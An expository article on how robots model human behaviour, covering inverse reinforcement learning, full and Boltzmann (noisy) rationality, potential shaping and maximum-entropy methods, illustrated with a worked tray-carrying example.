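# Models of human behaviour in robotics and what they assume about rationality

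## What a robot uses a model of human behaviour for

In robotics, a model of human behaviour is a mathematical description of how a person decides what to do. A robot that works near people needs one because its best action usually depends on what they do. A driverless car has to judge whether the driver in the next lane will let it merge, and a robot arm that a disabled user steers with a joystick has to work out which object the user wants. The first formal models of human behaviour date from almost 300 years ago, according to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021).

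*Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis, 2023) describes a factory where a person sets out car parts and a robot welds them together. The robot could wait for a command or until the parts are in place, but it would be a better partner if it could work out which stage of the assembly the person has reached and where the next part will go. What a robot most needs to know depends on the job. A robot moving through a room with people in it mostly needs to know where they will be in the next moment, and designers seldom model anything deeper. In shared autonomy, where a person steers the robot through crude or partial input and the robot fills in the rest, nearly all the difficulty is in finding out what the person wants.

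### Prediction and inference

A robot can meet both needs with the same model, run in opposite directions. The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths call these forward and inverse models. A forward model predicts a person's actions from their goals and beliefs, while an inverse model infers their probable goals and beliefs from their actions. The inverse model depends on the forward one, because to infer what someone wants from seeing them turn left, a robot has to know how likely people with different goals would be to turn left.

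*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a system that predicts a person's actions from possible goals and infers the person's goal from their actions, in one loop. A person and a robot work on a construction that they see from different sides, and the robot does not know the person's goal. For each candidate goal, a large language model generates the actions that a person with that goal would plausibly take. The system compares these with what the person did and shifts its belief towards the goals that fit. It revises the belief again whenever the person places a piece, removes one or sends a message.

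A designer could model human behaviour without reference to goals, by recording what people do and fitting a function from situations to actions. Dragan's lecture slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, contrast this "black-box" approach with one that assumes people have intentions. Human behaviour is a small part of all the behaviour that is mathematically possible, and assuming intent narrows the robot's search to roughly that part. Ho and Griffiths offer a related reason to model goals. Engineers want a model that is accurate and also carries over to new situations, and someone who knows what a person values can derive what that person will do in a situation that nobody has recorded. The weak point is the account of how people get from values to actions, because the derivation is only as good as that account. Ho and Griffiths describe having to tell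 engineers who ask for the latest model of human behaviour, in a form that plugs into a controller, that no such model exists.

### The tray example and the basic definitions

The following example illustrates these terms and returns in later sections. A person carries a tray across a room. The short route takes 4 seconds but crosses a wet patch, while the long route is dry and takes 6 seconds. The person's reward is minus the number of seconds taken, minus a further $w$ if they cross the patch, so $w$ measures in seconds how much they mind crossing it. A robot in the room knows all of this except $w$, which is either 1 or 4. Before it sees the person act, it gives the two values equal probability.

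| Route | Time | Total reward if $w=1$ | Total reward if $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the wet patch | 4 seconds | −5 | −8 |
| Long, dry | 6 seconds | −6 | −6 |

The robot can use the model in both directions. It predicts the route so that it can keep out of the way, and it estimates $w$ to help it decide, for example, whether to mop the patch before the next trip.

Roboticists usually write this kind of task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has five parts: a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

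The objective is the reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. It is the part of the MDP that the robot does not know. $\theta$ labels the candidate objectives, and $r_\theta$ is the reward function of a person of type $\theta$. In the tray example, $\theta$ is $w$.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The Q-value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards:

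$$Q^{\pi}_{\theta}(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}_{\theta}(s',a')$$

The formula adds the reward of the current step to the discounted value of what follows, averaged over where the person may end up and what they may do there. The tray example doesn't need this formula. The person makes only one choice, the route, at the start, so without discounting the Q-values are the totals in the table.

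A human model maps an objective $\theta$ to the policy that a person with that objective is assumed to follow, written $P(a\mid s,\theta)$. The table gives the person's objective for each value of $w$, but it contains no action probabilities. The human model determines whether someone with $w=1$ takes the short route always, usually or half the time.

### Bayes' rule over objectives

Let $b(\theta)$ be the robot's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each candidate objective. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

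$$b'(\theta)=\frac{b(\theta)\,P(a\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,P(a\mid s,\theta')}$$

The robot raises or lowers the probability of each objective according to how likely the action was under that objective, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a series of actions, the robot applies the rule once per action.

In robotics, inferring an objective from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and many IRL methods use this rule or an approximation to it. Cognitive science has a closely related method called Bayesian inverse planning, which *AutoToM* (2025) describes as inverting a model of a rational agent to recover the beliefs and goals behind its behaviour. Assistive robots use the rule too. Hoffman and colleagues cite work by Jain and Argall, whose robot assigns a probability to each goal the user may have, updates these probabilities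 using evidence such as the user's nonverbal actions and how near each goal is, and then acts on the most probable goal.

When there are only two candidates, the rule is easier to read as a statement about odds:

$$\frac{b'(\theta_1)}{b'(\theta_2)}=\frac{b(\theta_1)}{b(\theta_2)}\times\frac{P(a\mid s,\theta_1)}{P(a\mid s,\theta_2)}$$

When a robot infers which of two sorts of person it is watching, only the ratio of the two action probabilities affects how much it updates. If both sorts would take an action nine times in ten, the robot learns nothing from seeing it. If one sort would take it nine times in a hundred and the other once in a hundred, the odds shift by a factor of nine towards the first sort, even though the action was unlikely either way. An inference can therefore depend on the model's probabilities for rare actions, which designers have the least data to check.

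Prediction uses the same ingredients. The robot does not know $\theta$, so it averages the human model's predictions over its belief:

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,P(a\mid s,\theta)$$

In the tray example, a person with $w=1$ takes the short route with probability $p_1$, and a person with $w=4$ takes it with probability $p_4$. Before observing the person, the robot considers the two values of $w$ equally likely, so it predicts the short route with probability $\tfrac12 p_1+\tfrac12 p_4$. If the person then takes that route, the probability that $w=1$ becomes $p_1/(p_1+p_4)$, since the equal priors cancel.

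A person has the same $w$ on every trip, so to predict several trips the robot has to find the probability of the whole sequence for each $w$ and then average. If the trips are independent once $w$ is fixed, the chance of two short trips in a row is $\tfrac12 p_1^2+\tfrac12 p_4^2$. This is larger than the square of the one-trip prediction whenever $p_1$ and $p_4$ differ, because one short trip is evidence that the person has the $w$ that makes short trips more likely.

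All of these formulas use the human model, $P(a\mid s,\theta)$, which stays as the designer wrote it. Each observation changes only the belief about $\theta$. If the person chooses in some other way, the robot will still explain their behaviour by whichever objective fits least badly. A designer can have the robot infer unknown features of the model along with $\theta$, but whether behaviour alone can identify both is a hard problem.

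### Four questions for any human model

Any model $P(a\mid s,\theta)$ includes assumptions about what the person wants, what they believe, how they choose, and whether they take the robot's own actions into account. It includes these assumptions even if the designer never thought about them.

The model represents what the person might want with a list of candidate objectives. In the tray example, the list covers only time and wet floors, so a robot using it could never discover that the person took the long route to say hello to someone. Hoffman and colleagues complain that the literature uses "intention" loosely, to mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference, depending on the paper.

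The Q-values should be calculated from the states and transition probabilities the person believes in, which may differ from the true ones. Someone who has not noticed the wet patch will see only a 4-second route and a 6-second route, so their choice will carry no information about $w$. Some robots try to estimate such beliefs directly. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) have a robot infer from its own observations what a human teammate believes about the household they are both moving through, first in simulation and then on a physical robot.

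The person's choice rule converts Q-values into probabilities, and most of the disagreement about rationality is over this step. Purely psychological descriptions tend to leave it out. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the capacity to explain and predict what others do by ascribing mental states to them, such as goals, beliefs and desires. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces how roboticists adopted the idea from the early 2000s. Goals and beliefs describe what a person wants and thinks is true, but a robot that has to assign a probability to each action also needs a rule for how the person chooses.

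The last question is whether the person reacts to the robot. If the robot rolls towards the short route, a person heading there may change course, or may expect the robot to stop. Hoffman and colleagues say this adaptability is among the main reasons why humans are hard to reason about, since it makes "any inference expire quickly". Whether people react also matters when engineers train a robot against simulated people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) distinguishes open-loop models, which generate human actions independently of what the robot does, from interactive models, which adapt to it. Either kind can stand in for real people during training, and the model's quality directly affects what the robot learns.

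An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a model that answers all four questions explicitly. In this model, a person has a goal and holds beliefs about how other people will behave, which reflect social norms and may be wrong. The person acts partly from habit and partly by deliberate but imperfect choice, in which better actions are more probable. The model also includes the person's beliefs about the robot's actions. Its stated purpose is to give the robot the right incentives. This differs from predicting people as accurately as possible, and the best answers to the four questions depend on the model's purpose.

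The main kinds of human model differ in what they assume about what a person wants and how they choose. A fully rational person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. A noisily rational person takes better actions more often, and a single number sets how much more often. A systematically biased person departs from the best choice in a repeated direction, for example because they hold a false belief or look only a short way ahead. A short guide by the ASU RISE Lab, a university robotics group, has the same three headings but calls the last kind "suboptimal". In game-theoretic models, the person also responds to the robot, and in pedagogic models, the person acts partly to show the robot what they want. Purely data-driven models fit the policy directly to recorded behaviour without modelling an objective, so they don't separate what a person wants from how they choose.

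### How surveys divide the field

The large surveys use a different breakdown, mainly because they focus more on prediction than on inference. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) covers 200 models of human drivers. It describes each driver by an observation function (what the driver sees), an update rule for the driver's internal state, a policy, and a function for how the vehicle then moves. It defines a driver model as a collection of assumptions, explicit or not, about those four functions. The observation function and the update rule cover roughly what the driver believes, and the policy covers how the driver chooses. What the driver wants is part of the internal state.

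Brown and colleagues sort the models by task. They place 107 under intention estimation (whether a car will change lane, for example), 45 under trait estimation (how aggressive or attentive a driver is) and 137 under motion prediction, with many models in more than one group. The first two tasks involve inference, while the third is prediction. Nearly all the trait models keep only a single best estimate and discard the uncertainty that Bayes' rule would preserve.

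The driver survey also includes a model without an objective, the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a standard formula for following the car in front. It has five adjustable parameters, including a desired time gap and a maximum desired speed. These parameters adjust a control rule that calculates acceleration from distance and speed. The simulated driver does not weigh options, even though the parameters sound like preferences. Other models in the survey put similar quantities into a reward function that the driver is assumed to optimise. Brown and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of parameter but note that they often represent the same intuitive notion.

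Brown and colleagues distinguish three ways of predicting traffic by how they treat drivers' reactions to one another. Some models forecast each car's whole path independently, which is fast and can work very well over short horizons but quickly becomes less accurate over longer ones. Others simulate all the cars together, with each driver reacting at every step to what they have just observed. In game-theoretic models, drivers also anticipate what the others will do.

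Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, survey methods for predicting where pedestrians, and to a lesser extent cyclists and vehicles, will go. They group the methods by how each one models the cause of motion. Physics-based methods extend the present movement using an explicit equation, such as constant velocity. Pattern-based methods learn typical paths from recorded ones. Planning-based methods reason about where the person is heading and how they might get there. These include "forward planning", which uses a reward function the designer fixes beforehand, and "inverse planning", which estimates the reward function or the action model from observed paths. Ho and Griffiths use similar terms for a different distinction, since both kinds of planning method in this survey produce predictions. The survey separately classifies methods by the information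 they use about the surroundings, including pedestrian attributes such as age, head orientation and whether the person has noticed the robot.

More recent reviews classify models in similar ways. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier survey that sorts deep-learning predictors by input form, method and output form. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) divides intent inference into probabilistic models, which depend on assumptions about human behaviour, and neural models, which depend on enough training data. Hoffman and colleagues make much the same division and note that a Bayesian model is easy to interpret but sensitive to the designer's assumptions, while a neural network assumes less and is often more accurate, but good data about people working with robots are hard to collect. Research on language models has added new categories. *How Do We Research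 Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, lists 39 papers under "task intent formulation" and 19 under "human model alignment".

Neither Brown and colleagues nor Rudenko and colleagues group models by the degree of rationality they assume. Rudenko and colleagues start from the premise that people are non-erratic and head for an optimal or near-optimal outcome. They call this premise typical of the field, because prediction would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed. Their survey would therefore put a planner that never errs in the same category as one that often does. This probably does little harm to a forecast one or two seconds ahead, since a person in mid-stride will mostly carry on as before. The difference matters much more when a robot is estimating $w$, because the estimate depends on $p_1$ and $p_4$, which come from the assumption about rationality.

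## The fully rational person

The premise that people head for an optimal or near-optimal outcome has a strict form, in which a person always takes an action with the highest expected total reward. Let $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ be the Q-value of an action when the person acts as well as possible from the next step onwards. The human model is then

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)>0\quad\text{only if}\quad Q^*_\theta(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q^*_\theta(s,a')$$

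Any action even slightly below the maximum has probability zero. If several actions tie for the maximum, the formula doesn't specify how the person picks among them, so the designer has to add a rule, such as giving each the same probability.

The formula makes four assumptions about the person. They know the true transition probabilities, so they have no false beliefs about the world. They can follow the consequences of every action to the end of the task, however long it is. Their objective doesn't change during the task. They always carry out the action they chose. In the tray example, someone with $w=4$ might cross the wet patch because they hadn't seen it, didn't think beyond the first few steps, were suddenly in a hurry, or were bumped by somebody. A robot that assumes full rationality will infer $w=1$ in every case.

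### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

The idea of inferring preferences from choices is older than robotics. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes IRL as roughly the same idea. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked a similar question about machines, namely which quadratic cost functions, if any, a given linear control rule minimises. Engineers call this problem inverse optimal control.

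Scientists who study movement have often started from an assumed objective and predicted the movements that would optimise it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) cites Hogan's 1984 account of primate limb movement, which assumes that primates minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Simple objectives like this, usually written by hand, are often enough to explain complicated movements.

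Stuart Russell posed the inverse question for MDPs in 1998. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, he had already noticed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one of them.

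### Which objectives fit optimal behaviour

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let the vector $R$ list the reward of each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for taking action $a$ in every state. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action }a$$

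where the inequality has to hold in every state. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward from each state if the person carries on with the observed policy. So the condition requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to.

The objective $R=0$, like any constant reward, always satisfies the condition because it makes every policy optimal, including the one the person followed. Many candidates remain after excluding these. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) show in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if some objective makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even when multiples of the same objective count as one. More recordings of the same task cannot narrow the candidates, because the condition already assumes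 that the robot knows the whole policy.

In the tray example, the long route is optimal when $-6\ge-4-w$, which means $w\ge2$. A person with $w=4$ and a person with $w=40$ would both take it every time.

### Potential shaping

Objectives that look like opposite tastes can also produce identical behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, came to this idea through a practical problem. Engineers often add extra rewards to help a machine learn faster, but these can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, recounts a case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start.

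Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The potential $\Phi$ assigns each state a number of the engineer's choosing. A circular ride then earns no extra reward overall, because leaving a state cancels what the rider gained by reaching it.

In a two-state example, a person is either at a desk or on a sofa, and at each step stays or moves to the other. The discount factor is ½. Under the first objective, staying on the sofa for a step earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The second objective adds shaping with $\Phi(\text{desk})=0$ and $\Phi(\text{sofa})=4$.

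| Action | First reward | First Q-value | Second reward | Second Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move to the sofa | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay on the sofa | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Move to the desk | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

Staying on the sofa, for instance, now earns $1+\tfrac12\times4-4=-1$. Both Q-values on the sofa fall by 4, the potential of the sofa, and those at the desk stay the same. The gap between the two actions' Q-values in each state is unchanged, so both people walk to the sofa and stay there. One enjoys sitting on it, while the other enjoys sitting down but dislikes every moment after that and stays only because getting up would be worse.

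A robot that picks the wrong one of these objectives can do harm if it also gets the discount factor wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy under the first objective is still to go to the sofa, but under the second it is to leave the sofa and stay at the desk. Cao and colleagues use this dependence to show that, for a softened version of optimal choice, demonstrations under two different discount factors can resolve the ambiguity.

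Potential shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity in any one task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes all the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies unchanged. One can assign any value to each state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to produce those values, and make every other action worse by any amount. The penalty for getting up from the sofa could be 4 or 4,000, because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

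Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if all the objectives that fit lead to the same result when the robot uses them. A robot that only has to repeat the task it watched can work with any of them. But suppose someone blocks the dry route in the tray example, so that the detour takes 20 seconds. A person with $w=4$ now crosses the wet patch, and a person with $w=40$ takes the detour. The robot can't work out from the trips it saw earlier which route to expect.

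Watching the person in varied situations would narrow the range of possible values of $w$. If they still take the dry route when it lasts 7 seconds, $w$ is at least 3, and if they give it up at 9 seconds, $w$ is at most 5. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) credits Amin and Singh with the general version of this remedy, which requires optimal behaviour across a class of environments.

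### How maximum-margin methods choose

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the objective that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Their method adds up the gaps between the observed action and the next best one in each state, then subtracts a penalty for large rewards. It also caps the size of each reward, because otherwise doubling the objective would double the gaps.

They called these criteria heuristics, and the tray example shows why. Suppose $w$ could be anything from 0 to 10 and the robot has seen one long trip. The gap between the routes is $w-2$, so the method picks $w=10$, the largest value allowed. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of $w$, it still picks 10 if $\lambda$ is below 1, but it picks 2 if $\lambda$ is above 1. The trip established only that $w\ge2$, and the designer's cap and penalty determined which value in that range the method picked.

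Abbeel and Ng showed how a robot can perform well without recovering the right objective. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. If the robot matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, it earns the same reward whatever the true weights are.

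Their algorithm starts from a random policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until no weights give the demonstrator a margin above a small tolerance. Some mixture of the collected policies then performs within that tolerance of the demonstrator. This guarantee holds even if the demonstrator is not optimal, although the robot then only matches their imperfect performance.

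Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a highway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, while the "nasty" one sought them out. The algorithm's driving looked like the demonstration in all five styles, and it gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and 0.234 for the nasty one. They had no explicit true objective against which to score the results.

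### Contradictory trips and slack variables

Under full rationality, someone with $w=1$ always takes the short route and someone with $w=4$ never does, so the missing probabilities in the tray example are $p_1=1$ and $p_4=0$. If a person takes the long route even once, $w$ must be 4, given that 1 and 4 are the only candidates.

Suppose the same person takes the short route the next day. The probability of one long and one short trip is $0\times1=0$ if $w=1$ and $1\times0=0$ if $w=4$. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the robot can conclude nothing about $w$. The same would happen after a hundred long trips and one short trip.

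Adding more candidate values of $w$ does not improve the robot's inference much. If the list included $w=2$, at which the two routes tie, the robot would assign probability 1 to that value, because only an indifferent person could take both routes without making a mistake.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, offered a first repair. Armstrong and Mindermann credit them with the first explicit treatment of suboptimal behaviour in IRL. For each demonstrated path $y_i$, let $f_i(y)$ be the feature totals of any path $y$ through the same map, $u$ the weights to learn, and $L_i(y)$ a measure of how far $y$ departs from the demonstration, such as the number of places it visits that the demonstrator did not. In a simplified form, the method minimises

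$$\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2+C\sum_i\zeta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad u\cdot f_i(y_i)+\zeta_i\ \ge\ u\cdot f_i(y)+L_i(y)\ \text{ for every }y$$

with every $\zeta_i$ at least zero. Without the $\zeta_i$, each demonstration would have to beat every other path, and beat very different paths by a wide margin. The slack variable $\zeta_i$ lets a demonstration fall short, at a price set by $C$. The zero objective is no longer a free solution either. It gives every path the same reward, so it needs slack to make up the whole margin.

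If we leave out the margin $L_i$ to simplify the arithmetic, the slack for each of the two contradictory trips is how much worse the person's route was than the other route. If $w=1$, the long trip was a mistake with a slack of 1 second, and the short trip was right. If $w=4$, the short trip was a mistake with a slack of 2 seconds, and the long trip was right. The robot picks $w=1$ because it requires less slack. With three long trips and one short one, the total slack is 3 seconds for $w=1$ and 2 seconds for $w=4$, so the robot picks $w=4$.

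The robot now has an answer, but slack measures only the size of a mistake, not the probability that a person makes one. The robot can't work out from slack totals of 1 and 2 how confident to be in $w=1$, or how often to expect the long route tomorrow.

### Evidence for and against the model

The main argument for assuming that people optimise is that the resulting model can transfer to new situations, which is the reason Ho and Griffiths give for modelling goals at all. Motorway traffic differs every time, so a robot can't simply replay a demonstrated path. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly. However, the expert in that test was an optimal program, so the result is evidence about transfer but doesn't show whether people behave optimally.

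Ratliff and colleagues showed their planner one route, chosen by a human trainer, on a satellite image and tested it on a different part of the map. When the trainer's route kept to the road, the planner followed roads in the new area, and when the route kept to the trees, the planner stayed among trees. In a second experiment, with laser data from a helicopter, they also trained a classifier to predict the trainer's next move. It was right between 70% and 85% of the time, but the paths it produced were poor, while the planner's paths often matched the trainer's well. Ratliff and colleagues aimed to reproduce the trainer's behaviour. They did not claim to have found what the trainer wanted, and they were agnostic about whether a true reward function lay behind the behaviour.

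That distinction limits how far the successes support full rationality. An objective can be good enough for copying a route and still be wrong about the person, so Skalse and Abate separate these two uses of IRL. The model is most plausible for short, practised actions such as reaching for a cup, because people have had thousands of attempts to get close to the best movement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs restrict IRL on tasks that people don't find trivial. People would also most want a robot's help with those tasks. Even small departures from optimality matter, since Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality model tolerates no misspecification.

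The assumption persists in theoretical work on IRL, where researchers often define their target as the set of all objectives under which the expert's policy is optimal in every state. It is also still taught. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture by Oh in a 2026 robot-learning course at Seoul National University, derives Ng and Russell's condition from the assumption that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Another of Oh's lectures covers maximum margin planning and then maximum-entropy IRL, which replaces the perfect planner with one that sometimes takes worse routes. Armstrong and Mindermann reported in 2017 that this second approach had already mostly displaced the first in research.

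## The noisily rational person and the options open to them

A noisily rational person usually takes the better option but may take any of them. The standard version of this idea, Boltzmann rationality, borrows a formula from statistical physics. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a rationality coefficient $\beta$:

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_\theta(s,a')\big)}$$

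At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach full rationality. The choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. If one option is better than another by $\Delta$, the person is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely to take it. In the tray example with $\beta=1$, an advantage of one second makes a route 2.7 times as likely as the other, and an advantage of two seconds makes it 7.4 times as likely.

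| Route | Probability if $w=1$ | Probability if $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Short, across the wet patch | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Long, dry | 0.27 | 0.88 |

After one long trip, the robot gives $w=4$ a probability of $0.88/(0.88+0.27)=0.77$, whereas a robot that assumed full rationality would be certain of it. If the person takes the short route the next day, the probability of $w=4$ drops to 0.35. As with slack variables, $w=1$ is then more probable because it requires the smaller mistake. The Boltzmann robot can also forecast the third day, and gives the long route a 48% chance.

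A person's mistakes also help the robot estimate $w$. If the person were fully rational, the robot could not tell $w=4$ from $w=40$. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, someone with $w=4$ crosses the wet patch on about 12 trips in 100, and someone with $w=40$ practically never does. The robot can only use this difference if it knows $\beta$, because someone with $w=4$ and a much higher $\beta$ would hardly ever cross either.

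### Where the exponential comes from

The formula has several independent justifications, and they give $\beta$ different meanings. One comes from mathematical psychology, where Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) starts from a consequence of this axiom, that each option $o$ has a positive desirability $v(o)$ and people choose it with probability $v(o)/\sum_{o'}v(o')$. The axiom doesn't determine $v$, so deriving the Boltzmann formula also requires assuming that desirability is the exponential of reward. One reason to assume this is that adding the same amount to every option's reward shouldn't change the probabilities of the person's choices, and the exponential is the only smooth function that guarantees this.

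Economists reach the same formula through random utility. The person always takes the option that seems best to them, which is the one with the highest sum of the reward and a random term that the robot can't see. If the random terms are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale $1/\beta$, the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. At $\beta=1$ in the tray example, the random term has a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds. It might be a misjudgement of the distance, or it might be a good reason that is missing from the robot's model, such as wanting to say hello to someone, in which case the person looks noisy to the robot without having made a mistake.

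Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to the formula from the problem that Abbeel and Ng had left open. Many different mixtures of policies match a demonstrator's feature expectations, and matching alone gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\xi P(\xi)\log P(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a path. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the features require. With $f(\xi)$ for a path's feature totals and $u$ for the reward weights, the solution is

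$$P(\xi)\propto e^{\,u\cdot f(\xi)}$$

This justification concerns what the modeller knows, not how people think. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reason to accept it anyway. Suppose an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and the modeller is penalised for giving low probability to what then happens. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected penalty.

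Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the argument to people. They assume a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by some amount $\epsilon$ on average. The maximum-entropy distribution over such a person's choices is again Boltzmann, and a larger $\epsilon$ means a smaller $\beta$. In the tray example with $\beta=1$, the average shortfall is about a quarter of a second per trip for either value of $w$.

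The most psychological justification treats thinking as costly. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that has to choose a direction in which to flee. By the time it had compared every path, a predator would have eaten it. In their model, a decision-maker starts with prior probabilities $p_0$ over the options, perhaps from habit, and pays to change them. They assume that the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, that costs add up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable state costs more. These axioms force the cost to be logarithmic. The decision-maker then picks the probabilities $p$ that maximise

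$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)-\frac1\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

where $U(x)$ is the value of option $x$. The first sum is the expected gain and the second is the cost of the thinking. The solution is $p(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$, which is the Boltzmann formula if the person starts out indifferent.

If the person doesn't start out indifferent, the prior can change the prediction a lot. Suppose someone with $w=4$ has taken the short route for years and starts with $p_0=0.9$ on it. At $\beta=1$ they still take it 55% of the time, while the plain formula gives 12%. A robot that assumed they started out indifferent would mistake the habit for not minding wet floors.

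These accounts share the formula but differ on when $\beta$ should change. If $\beta$ reflects the effort of thinking, it should fall when the person is in a hurry. If it reflects reasons the robot can't see, giving the person more time won't raise it.

### Noise over actions, paths and chance events

A designer also has to decide whether the modelled person takes their own future mistakes into account. Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies the formula to each action separately and uses the optimal Q-values $Q^*$. This describes a person who may err at this step but evaluates their options as if they would never err again. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent alternative in which the Q-values allow for the person's future noise. This version doesn't always have a unique solution, although Cundy and Filan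 had no trouble with that in practice.

Ziebart and colleagues instead applied the noise to whole paths. They illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. Path 3 separates from the other two at the start, and paths 1 and 2 split later. If the person chooses among whole paths, each path has probability 1/3. If they choose one action at a time using optimal Q-values, the first fork is an even choice, so path 3 gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. On the return trip, the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change. Ziebart and colleagues consider action-level noise defective because it gives equally good plans different probabilities and can make the best plan less probable than a worse one. Their objection is strongest when paths 1 and 2 separate early. If the two paths differ only in the last few metres, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is arguably the better prediction.

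Chance events cause a different problem. Suppose a person can take the stairs, which always take 6 seconds, or a lift, which takes 2 or 10 seconds with equal probability. They care only about time, and $\beta=1$. Both options take 6 seconds on average, so noise over actions gives each a probability of 1/2. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that weights each action by the expected exponential of its possible rewards. The stairs get a weight of $e^{-6}\approx0.0025$, and the lift gets $\tfrac12e^{-2}+\tfrac12e^{-10}\approx0.068$. The approximation therefore predicts that the person will take the lift 96% of the time, as if they expected it to be fast.

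The approximation assumes that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Where that assumption fails, the robot's inferences will be wrong too. If people in fact took the lift half the time, a robot using this model would have to conclude that they disliked lifts by the equivalent of 3.3 seconds.

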